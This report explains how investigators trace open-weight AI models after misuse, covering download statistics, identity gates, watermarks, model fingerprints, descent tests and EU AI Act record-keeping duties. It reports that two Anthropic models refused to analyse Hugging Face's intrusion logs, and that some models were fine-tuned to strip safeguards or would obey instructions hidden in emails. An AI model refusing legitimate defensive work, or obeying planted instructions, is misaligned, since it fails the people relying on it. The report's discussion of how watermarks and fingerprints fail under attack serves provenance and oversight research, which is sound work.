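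A checksum can't identify an altered copy, though, and altered copies are common. People often quantise a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. This changes the checksum completely, even if the model behaves almost as before. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face. Repackagers could help by publishing the checksum of each converted file beside that of the original, but investigators would still need other methods to identify privately altered copies.

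### What download records reveal

Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there, analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025. About 1.88 million models were available by then, but the 851,000 downloaded at least 200 times accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

These download figures are only a rough guide to use. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while automated software may download the same model every day without using it for anything. Longpre and colleagues mention that a popular program for running models regularly downloads a small, outdated one for its own tests. To reduce such distortions, they counted at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, ignored models more than a year old. The data don't include copies obtained from other websites.

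A developer learns little about who downloads its model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts requests for certain files on its own servers, and the user's computer sends no extra information. Organisations on an expensive plan can also get an anonymised log of every request for the models they publish. Hugging Face itself can presumably see internet addresses, as any website can, and the accounts of logged-in users. An investigator would have to ask Hugging Face for those details, and the published documentation doesn't make clear how long the company keeps them.

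An employer might want to know whether someone on its staff downloaded a particular model. Hugging Face can show an organisation how much data each member has downloaded and the date of the latest download, but not which files. A total of 64 gigabytes might be one large model or several small ones.

Even a complete list of downloaders would identify only people who could have used the model. If 50,000 people had downloaded the model behind an attack, the list would mainly help investigators check a suspect they had already found by other means.

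Licence acceptances narrow the list further, but few downloads require them. In a sample of the most popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, about 2.4% of downloads in 2025 were of models whose users first had to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required users to share information about themselves. An acceptance can show that someone knew the rules, which may matter in court, but it doesn't prevent a breach. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's Llama models had been put to Chinese military use although their licence prohibited it.

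### Declared parent models

Someone who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face can name the model it was based on. Researchers can connect these declarations into family trees, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) does for the platform, which had almost two million models. If the shop's agent fails because of a fault in its base model, investigators can use the tree to find other models to test and, through those models' pages, people to warn.

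The tree depends on people describing their models properly, and many don't. Only 67% of the models in that study had a model card, the page that describes what a model is and how to use it, which left more than 600,000 without one. Half of the cards were about 240 words or shorter.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites Pepe and colleagues' earlier analysis of 159,000 models, of which only 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training datasets. Popular models seem to be better documented. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models without a documented licence accounted for 31% of downloads in 2025. But the share of downloads that were of models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025.

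The missing information matters most when someone has modified a model for a harmful purpose. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Many of these models are easy to find because their names mention the change, but someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could leave the parent field blank or never upload the model. Cursor's Composer 2 was missing from any such tree simply because the company offered it only through its own product.

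Researchers can also infer a model's parent from its weights. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a platform the size of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and people may upload thousands of new models in a day. Most methods also assume that a model has one parent, so they can't handle models made by merging several others. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of widely used open-weight models and found no mention of provenance methods, though they caution that developers may use such methods without reporting them.

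### Rented computers and victims' machines

A computer rental company normally doesn't see its customers' prompts, but it knows who paid, which machines they used and for how long. It may keep billing records for years, much longer than activity logs would be kept under a 30-day policy. An investigator who has traced an attack to a rented server can use these records to look for the operator.

Such records are more likely to exist for large models. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with about 406 million parameters or fewer, according to Longpre and colleagues. Models that size take up less than a gigabyte and can run on an ordinary laptop. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters, and few people own enough hardware to run them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Those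 groups might rent the machines, but they might also own them or steal access to someone else's.

Google reported suspected thefts of this kind in September 2026. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a group Google links to China is suspected of breaking into organisations' cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there. SiliconANGLE adds that another attacker used an exposed access token in April to start powerful machines at a victim's expense. In such a case, the cloud company's records would name the victim as the customer.

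The victim therefore has to notice the theft. Ticong advises organisations to match any sudden rise in computing use or cost to an approved project and a named person. That might be difficult at a research centre where large computing bills are normal, and some of the same group's earlier intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. A victim who finds the rogue server should copy its disk before shutting it down. The disk might contain the model, the attackers' software and perhaps their prompts, none of which an investigator could get elsewhere.

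The code of the LAMEHUG malware contained both the name of the model it used and the prompts, so investigators could identify the model without help from its host. An attacker who keeps the model on a separate machine and sends only finished commands to the victim leaves much less evidence behind. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't identify the model from its log of an intrusion into its own systems.

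### Would identity checks on downloads restore traceability?

One proposal is to require people to prove who they are before they can download the weights. The developer would then have a record of who downloaded the model from it and when, and could send those people warnings.

The list would be complete only until somebody shared a copy. Suppose that each approved person has a probability *q* of eventually posting the weights in public. If *n* people act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

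*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

With *q* at one in a thousand, the probability is about 2% for 20 people, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. A gate can therefore keep a model traceable during a trial with a few security firms, but probably not after a release to the general public. The real risk could be higher, because somebody who wants to leak the weights has a reason to apply.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get the model without applying. An investigator who relied on Meta's list of researchers after that might have questioned hundreds of them about something done by a person who wasn't on the list.

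Copies of a gated model can also spread without anyone meaning to leak them. Meta gates its Llama models on Hugging Face, but other people convert them for particular software and publish the results under their own names. One such conversion, a compressed version of the small Llama 3.2 model, was among the ten most downloaded models released in the year to August 2025. Software can download it without the user accepting Meta's terms on the original page. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that limits on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

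Hugging Face could require every derived model to have the same gate as its parent, but it would first have to recognise the derived models. Other websites, including some in countries where no court could compel them, could still offer copies without checks. A developer could also give each approved person slightly different weights. If the differences survived later changes to the model, a leaked copy could be traced to the person who leaked it, but this would not identify the people who used the copy.

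A gate has some value for honest users because it gives the developer a way to contact them. If the developer discovers that its model obeys instructions hidden in emails, it can at least warn everyone who downloaded the model through the gate. An email address is enough for that, so checking passports would add little and would create another collection of identity documents that could be stolen.

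### Whether lost oversight justifies restricted release

Some researchers think the loss of oversight is a reason to release the most capable models gradually, or not to release their weights at all. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish a model only when they had credible evidence that they could manage its risks. They accept that open-weight models have not yet caused a widespread catastrophe, but warn against taking that as proof of safety. Their warning seems reasonable because few records exist. If nobody could identify the downloaded model used in an attack, the attack would not appear in any count of harm from open models.

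Casper and colleagues favour staged release partly because a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it still controls the model. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, citing the potential for misuse. It then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, whose framework was developed jointly by Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, present this as an example of choosing the right form of release instead of just deciding for or against openness.

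A staged release lets the developer keep ordinary logs for a period before the weights are released. These logs could show which kinds of misuse people attempt and help investigators recognise similar behaviour later. But an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them, so the logs probably understate the risk of misuse.

Developers could also try to keep some control permanently. In a split deployment, most of the model runs on the user's computer while a few of its layers stay on the developer's server. Every use then has to pass through that server, where the developer can count and limit it. But Casper and colleagues write that the computer and the server must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and that researchers have reconstructed the missing part when it was small. They also don't regard such a model as open-weight in the usual sense, since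 nobody outside the developer can run all of it.

Supporters of openness reply that closed models are harder for outsiders to investigate. With an open-weight model, a university or a victim's own expert can rerun an incident, alter the prompt and examine the model's internal activity without asking the developer for permission. Tse and colleagues list such independent scrutiny among the main benefits of open release, but add that outsiders need the skills to use their access.

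Defenders may also need a model that they control. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its systems after Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model refused to analyse the logs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Using GLM-5.2 also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the logs on Hugging Face's own systems, which the company counted as a benefit.

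The same privacy is valuable to people who aren't investigating anything. A clinic can use a local model to summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company, so the model's developer has no copy for its employees to read or a court to obtain. Some of what a developer sees as lost oversight is privacy that these users want, and a rule that forced local software to report their prompts would take it away.

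Tse and colleagues conclude that identity checks and monitoring have to move to the platforms that distribute models and the organisations that deploy them, because the developer no longer controls access. This makes sense for hosted use, since a host already processes every request and could be expected to keep the same records as a developer that sells access to a closed model. In the LAMEHUG case, that duty would have applied to the one company that handled the malware's requests. Businesses that run open models for customers could also keep logs on their own machines, under the same privacy limits as other business records.

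Neither duty would produce a log from a criminal who runs a downloaded model on private hardware. Restricting releases could prevent some of those cases, but only for future models, and only if other developers with comparable models did the same. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Restriction is therefore most justified for a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already available for download. Withholding the weights of a model that adds little to what people can already download would take a good deal away from researchers and private users, and investigators would still have almost the same gaps in their evidence.

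## Watermarks, signed metadata and model fingerprints

If nobody kept a log, investigators may still have a text that an AI wrote, a model file from a seized computer, or access to an app that runs an unknown model. A watermark can be evidence that a text came from a particular model. A model fingerprint, or a statistical test of descent, can be evidence that someone built one model from another. A digital signature can show that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it.

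Watermarks, signed metadata and model fingerprints don't identify the person who used the model. If the thief who wrote to the tenant had used Claude, a watermark might show that, but it wouldn't distinguish the thief from Claude's other users. To connect a model with a person, investigators still need something like an account, a payment or a seized computer.

### How a text watermark works

A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and a text watermark influences the choice according to a secret rule. In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the tokens on it somewhat more likely. The list changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd. A detector with the key can reconstruct each list and count the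 green tokens in the text.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the test, which in simpler notation is

*z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))*

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Someone writing without the key would use about *γT* green tokens by chance. The top of the fraction is the excess over that number, and the bottom is how much the count typically varies by chance.

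Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. This is strong evidence that a single suspicious letter is watermarked, but a platform that tested ten million human-written texts would still wrongly flag about 110.

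The formula also slightly underestimates the rate of false alarms, which is why *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) favors an exact binomial calculation. In this example, the exact calculation gives about 1 in 75,000, or roughly 130 false alarms in ten million. Both calculations treat the tokens as independent, which isn't true of a text that keeps repeating the same phrases.

Short texts are much harder to judge. If the email to the tenant had only 60 tokens and 65% were still green, *z* would be 2.3, and about one unmarked email in a hundred would score at least that high. Predictable text is also hard to judge. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called", after which the model has almost no choice. An agent's commands are often just as predictable, because a command to delete a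 database, for example, has to follow a fixed form. A watermark is therefore more likely to help with a long fraudulent letter than with an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

### What Claude's watermark can show

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text worldwide to comply with EU labelling rules. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that the system is based on SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method. The system covers both old and new models, but Anthropic cautions that on several older ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes settings such as the temperature.

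Because the watermark is in the choice of words, it can remain in the text through a chain of companies that each replace the customer's credentials. If the aggregator in the tenant's case had lost its records, investigators could still have used a watermark in a long enough email to identify which developer's model wrote it. A watermark might also have revealed that Moonshot was passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

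A watermark made with the same key for every customer can't show which customer requested the text. A developer could use a different key for each account, but whoever held the keys could then trace anonymous writing to its author's account. That would seriously invade the privacy of people who use a chatbot to help write a complaint about their employer.

Anthropic doesn't intend the mark as definitive proof that Claude wrote something. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a person who quotes Claude's text may reproduce the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that a press release drafted by a person could acquire the mark even if Claude only translated or tidied it. So a mark suggests that Claude processed the text, but not that it came up with the content.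 A missing mark is also only weak evidence that no AI was used, since the text may be too short, another model may have written it, or someone may have reworded it.

Outsiders can't test text for a watermark because AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. They have good reason to, since someone with the key could forge the mark and make another person's writing look like Claude's. But an investigator then has to rely on the developer, even when the developer's own model may be at fault. It would be better for an independent laboratory to hold the key under a duty of confidentiality.

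### Watermarks built into open weights

An ordinary watermark is added by the software that chooses each token, so people who run downloaded weights with their own software can leave it out. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds the watermark into the weights instead. It adds a fixed offset to the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token. The offset favours tokens from one of several "green lists", depending on the meaning of the preceding text, so that a paraphrase should receive a similar mark.

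Researchers generated texts of 200 tokens from marked versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of comparable human texts. It caught nearly all the marked texts, even after the researchers quantised the models. When another AI model paraphrased the texts, detection fell to 91% for Llama and 79% for Mistral. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model to follow instructions, the detector still caught all its news-style texts, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The 70% figure is probably more relevant, because people fine-tune a model this way to give it instructions.

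Other studies found steeper losses. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* (2025) was initially detected 92% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate. As the researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics, the watermark's detection scores fell by about half or more between the 300th and 1,500th training steps. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues also fine-tuned watermarked models on mathematics, then looked for the watermarks in the models' answers to mathematics questions. None of the watermarks they tested lasted.

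A false-alarm rate of 1% is also far too high for searching through many texts, since 5,000 unmarked emails would produce about 50 false matches. The rate may also differ for other kinds of writing. OpenStamp's detector scores a text by comparing how likely it is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual score of an unmarked text varies with its source. A detector calibrated on news stories might therefore raise false alarms at a different rate on legal contracts, and there is no general formula like the one for *z* to correct for this.

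### Signed metadata on images and other files

Images, recordings and documents can carry a signed statement of their origin. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which calls these statements content credentials. Suppose a customer sends the online shop an AI-generated photo of a broken vase and asks for a refund.

The generator first writes assertions, for example that AI created the image and which program did it. They include a hash of the image. The generator then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. As C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the generator usually stores inside the file. The shop's software can recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has changed the image, and check the signature against the signer's certificate. C2PA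 also maintains lists of trusted signers and trusted time-stamping services. A time stamp lets an investigator check years later whether the certificate was valid when the generator signed.

The signer is the company behind the generator, not the customer who asked for the picture. An earlier version of the C2PA standard explicitly allows a signer to be a device or service, to use a pseudonym, or to stay anonymous. A valid signature shows that the information is, in C2PA's words, "well-formed and free from tampering", and that the signer is on a known trust list. It doesn't show that the assertions are true, so a dishonest signer could attach a false statement that would pass these checks for as long as the signer stayed on the list.

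If the photo has a valid credential from an image generator, the shop has good reason to refuse the refund. A missing credential isn't evidence that the photo is genuine or that the customer removed something, because many cameras don't add credentials, websites often discard metadata when they compress a picture, and a screenshot is a new file without the old manifest.

The standard can partly compensate for lost metadata. According to imgkey's unofficial guide, a manifest can have a "soft binding", meaning a watermark or a description of the image that survives moderate changes. Software can use the binding to find the manifest again, but only if someone has kept a copy outside the file.

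### Signed model files

Developers can sign models in much the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation published a common format for this (OpenSSF, 2025). The developer lists every file in a release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), with a hash for each file, and signs the whole list once. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

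An attacker who controls a download page can replace both the model and its checksum, but a signature also ties the files to a publisher's identity. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature came from a particular IBM address, and the check fails if anyone has added, removed or modified a file. NVIDIA also signs each version of its models. Checking the signature would expose the swapped models that Unit 42 warned about, provided the user knew whose signature to expect.

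If the files on a seized computer pass the signature check, any strange behaviour must come from the prompts, the surrounding software or the original model. But a signature, like a checksum, can't show where an altered copy came from, so an investigator needs another method for that.

### Fingerprints trained into a model

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to give a peculiar answer to a peculiar question. If the developer later suspects that an app with an undisclosed base model uses those weights, it can ask the app that question. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same answer.

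Ordinary fine-tuning can erase this kind of secret. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested two older methods and a new one on three models with one to eight billion parameters. After fine-tuning, one of the older fingerprints was gone from all three models. The other was gone from the two smaller models and worked 40% of the time in the largest. The new method replaces the single question and answer with a statistical watermark that appears throughout the model's answers on a chosen subject. This watermark still worked every time after fine-tuning, and it also survived when another model paraphrased the answers.

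Merging, in which someone combines the weights of several models, can also remove a fingerprint. *KinGuard* (2026) merged a fingerprinted Llama model with one specialised in mathematics, in four ways. Two older fingerprints quickly disappeared, while KinGuard's own remained detectable almost 100% of the time.

In both studies, the method's inventors chose the tests, and someone determined to remove a fingerprint might try stronger attacks than those tested. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that researchers have already defeated fingerprints thought to be robust. Detecting a fingerprint is good evidence that a model descends from the fingerprinted one, but failing to detect it proves little.

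### Testing descent from the weights

If investigators have the files of both models, they may not need a fingerprint planted in advance. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain in the finished weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the units in a model's layers to test whether two models were trained separately. Each layer contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, so if two developers train models separately, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than any other unit. A fine-tuned copy mostly keeps the original model's order. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches fall in the same order. This gives an exact *p*-value, the chance that two unrelated models would match at least this well.

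A test for whether two models are related correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. It still recognised a model that had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much as its parent's original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

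Someone who deliberately disguises a model can defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second one that withstood the disguises they tried and can compare models with different architectures. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The second test's results behaved like *p*-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they will for other pairs.

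Some comparisons of weights are less robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two other measures of similarity dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models. Raw similarity scores can also mislead people who have nothing to compare them with. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

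The tool modelDNA compares a model on Hugging Face with a database of well-known base models. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a file that might be 15 gigabytes. Its developers tested it on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent models, and it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the database contained it. It also handled merged models, and recovered the proportions of one mixture to within 0.011 of the published values.

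The tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, but that isn't enough to show that false matches are extremely rare. Even if the comparisons were independent, a true error rate of nearly 3% would produce no errors about one time in twenty. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) makes the same calculation for its own fingerprint and reports that no false alarms in ten unmarked models is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. An accusation in court would need a much larger test or an exact *p*-value.

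### Testing descent from a model's answers

An investigator who can only send questions to an app has less evidence to use. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated control models, then compares the first token of each reply. It reports a relationship if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

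On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The proportion of false reports would be higher in a search where few of the suspects were related. Two medical models could also give similar answers because they were trained on similar textbooks, and the test might wrongly report that one was derived from the other if the controls were all general chatbots. Results like these are good enough for deciding which company to question, but not for proving a case against it.

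Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found stronger evidence in the order of the training data. A model memorizes examples from late in its training slightly better than those from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so memorization in a separately trained model should not follow the original model's training order. The test measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each example and checks whether it rises with the example's position in that order.

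The effect is tiny, with correlations of between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the chance of a coincidence was at most about one in a hundred million. The three models that came closest to going undetected had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also indicated that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the dataset from the one its developers named in the public documentation.

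The task is even harder when investigators have only a text. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens from an unmodified model, which rules out emails and social media posts. Another version repeats the last part of the developer's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a typical *p*-value of about 0.001, but the results varied widely. In experiments with very small models, moderate fine-tuning hid the connection between the text and the original model.

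### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation passes a teacher model's behaviour to a student model without passing on its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury's weight comparison in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separated distilled models from true descendants. This distinction is correct for the weights, but an investigator who looks only at weights will miss the connection if the student has learned a harmful habit from its teacher.

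A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked text can carry a faint trace of the watermark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked for this trace in 1,200 students they had trained on one teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. Allowing one false alarm in a thousand, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark's rule depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When the rule depended on three tokens, they detected 45%, compared with 1.3%. Compressing the student or training it further by reinforcement learning made little difference, but further training on unmarked text could weaken the evidence in its answers.

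*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the "teacher" model whose outputs were used to train another model, without a watermark. The method compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself and measures which possible teacher's answers have become more likely. It picked the right teacher in all 19 controlled experiments, each with four candidates. But these were simple cases with one teacher and one round of training, and a company that combined the outputs of several rivals would be harder to catch. The method also requires the probabilities the suspect model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't provide.

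### What would stand up without logs

Suppose police are investigating the break-in described earlier, by an unknown operator, and the developer of the open-weight model has no logs. How much the police can prove about the model depends mainly on what they seize.

| What investigators have | Best method | Strength of the evidence | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model files | Signature or checksum | Nearly conclusive | The signed release, and proof of whose signature it is |
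| Altered model files | Comparison of weights | Very strong with an exact *p*-value | The original weights, and unrelated models for comparison |
| Access to a running model | Test of training order | Very strong in most published tests | The training data in its original order |
| Access to a running model | Trained-in fingerprint | Strong if it has survived | The secret questions and answers |
| Access to a running model | Similarity of answers | Enough for a lead | Working copies of the possible parent and the control models |
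| A long text | Watermark built into the weights | Moderate, and weaker after paraphrase or fine-tuning | The key and the unmarked last layer |
| A short text or a list of commands | None that is reliable | Weak | – |

US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider, among other things, whether the method has been tested and whether its error rate is known. The exact tests of weights and training order do well by that standard. OpenStamp's detector does worse because its error rate on unfamiliar kinds of text is unknown. Even when a test gives a *p*-value of one in a hundred million, the chance of a mistake is far higher because the laboratory may have mixed up two files. A second laboratory should therefore repeat the test from the original evidence.

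The comparison material also has to be trustworthy. If a developer first reveals its secret question during a lawsuit, the other side can argue that the developer tried thousands of questions and picked one that happened to work. The developer can prevent this by giving an outside party a hash of the question and answer before releasing the model. It should also keep its old watermark keys and record when each was in use, because a key replaced in March is still needed to check a letter from February.

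Most of this material contains nothing about users, so a developer can keep it for decades with little risk to users' privacy. Training data is the main exception, since it may include personal or copyrighted text. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who won't disclose all of it could let outsiders run the test on part of it, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles. The keys and the unmarked layer need stronger protection, because a thief could use them to forge or remove a watermark.

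If a developer releases a model without a watermark or fingerprint, it can't add one to the copies people already have. It can still preserve the original weights and the training order, which support the strongest tests of descent in the table. Those tests would let police establish which model was on a seized server. If police never find the server, they will probably have only the commands that reached the victim, which are too short and predictable to identify the model.

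## Laws that require records to be kept

In most of the cases described so far, the evidence survived because a company had chosen to keep it. Legislators can require companies to keep such evidence, but as of December 2026, most laws on AI records require documents about models, and few require anyone to keep a record of what a model did.

A law can impose any of three separate duties on a company: to build a system that can write logs, to keep the logs the system writes, or to keep documents about how the company built and tested the system. A vendor might build good logging into its software but let every customer delete the logs. It might also keep complete design documents for ten years, but an investigator could learn from them only how the vendor designed an agent, not why the agent sent out four hundred refunds in one night.

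### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, grades students or helps run the water supply, and safety components in products such as lifts. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the act showing the changes legislators made in July 2026.

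The act calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. If a software vendor sells a tool that ranks job applications, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The developer that trained the model inside the tool is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and different articles apply to it.

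| Article | Duty | Who has it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Vendor | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control | Vendor | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control | Employer | At least six months |
| 18 | Keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration that the system complies | Vendor | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
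| 53 | Write and update documents about the model | Developer | None in the article |
| 55 | Document and report serious incidents | Developer of a model with systemic risk | None in the article |

The vendor and the employer must keep logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them under their own sector's rules.

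Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a hiring tool's log to capture events that help people notice risks and monitor the system in use, but it doesn't list what the log must contain. The act sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. A hiring tool that recorded only the time and score of each application might therefore comply. But to find out why the tool had marked someone down, an investigator would also need the prompt, the model's answer and the version of the model.

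After six months, an investigator may have the tool's full technical documentation but no record of its use. Article 18 also requires each country to make sure the documents stay available if the vendor goes bankrupt, but there is no such rule for logs. Neither article requires anyone to keep the model itself, so the investigator may be unable to rerun it.

Authorities can demand logs from a vendor under Article 21, but a rejected applicant can't. Applicants would have to complain to an authority, request their own data under data protection law, or sue.

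Most of the agents in earlier examples wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering an online shop's complaints, tidying up its servers or writing letters for a thief. The act therefore wouldn't require anyone to keep logs of these agents, however much damage they did. It also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the logging duties wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's tests of its unreleased prototype.

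Open-source systems are generally exempt from the EU AI Act, but not if someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. A company that sells a hiring tool therefore can't avoid the act's logging duties by publishing the tool's code.

### Logs under a company's control

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The limit is practical because a provider can't preserve a file on a computer it can't access, but the act doesn't define what counts as control.

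If the vendor or the employer runs the hiring tool on its own machines, that company clearly controls the logs stored there. Control is divided if the tool runs on the vendor's servers and writes its logs to the employer's cloud storage, encrypted with the employer's key, while the vendor's software deletes them on a schedule. The vendor can then destroy logs it can't read, and the employer, who can read them, may not know about the deletion schedule. A regulator could reasonably hold both companies responsible, but each would have grounds for blaming the other.

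A company can also arrange to control fewer records. If a vendor sends all logs to the employers who are its customers and keeps no copy, its duty largely disappears and theirs grows. That may be better for applicants' privacy, but it leaves the evidence with the employer, the party an applicant is most likely to accuse.

Zero data retention at the developer doesn't conflict with these articles, because the vendor can record the prompts and answers itself and controls those copies. But if the developer returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, neither the vendor nor the employer controls the full reasoning trace, so neither has to keep it.

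### When the duties start

None of the log duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The amendment moved the start dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

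Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, as presented by Osborne Clarke, the rules apply to an existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays much the same might never have to keep a log. Vendors update their software often, so whether a system stays exempt will depend on which updates regulators consider significant. Vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the designs haven't changed.

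### Documents about general-purpose models

The duties on developers took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Under Article 53, a developer has to document how it trained, tested and evaluated its model, and give the authorities these documents on request. The developer also has to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The article sets no retention period, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to keep the documents for at least ten years after release. The documents give the model's name, version and release date, and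 describe its architecture, training data and distribution methods. Companies that build on the model can ask for the information they need and should normally get it within 14 days.

The ten-year requirement applies to many developers even if they don't sign the code. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the model's documentation for ten years.

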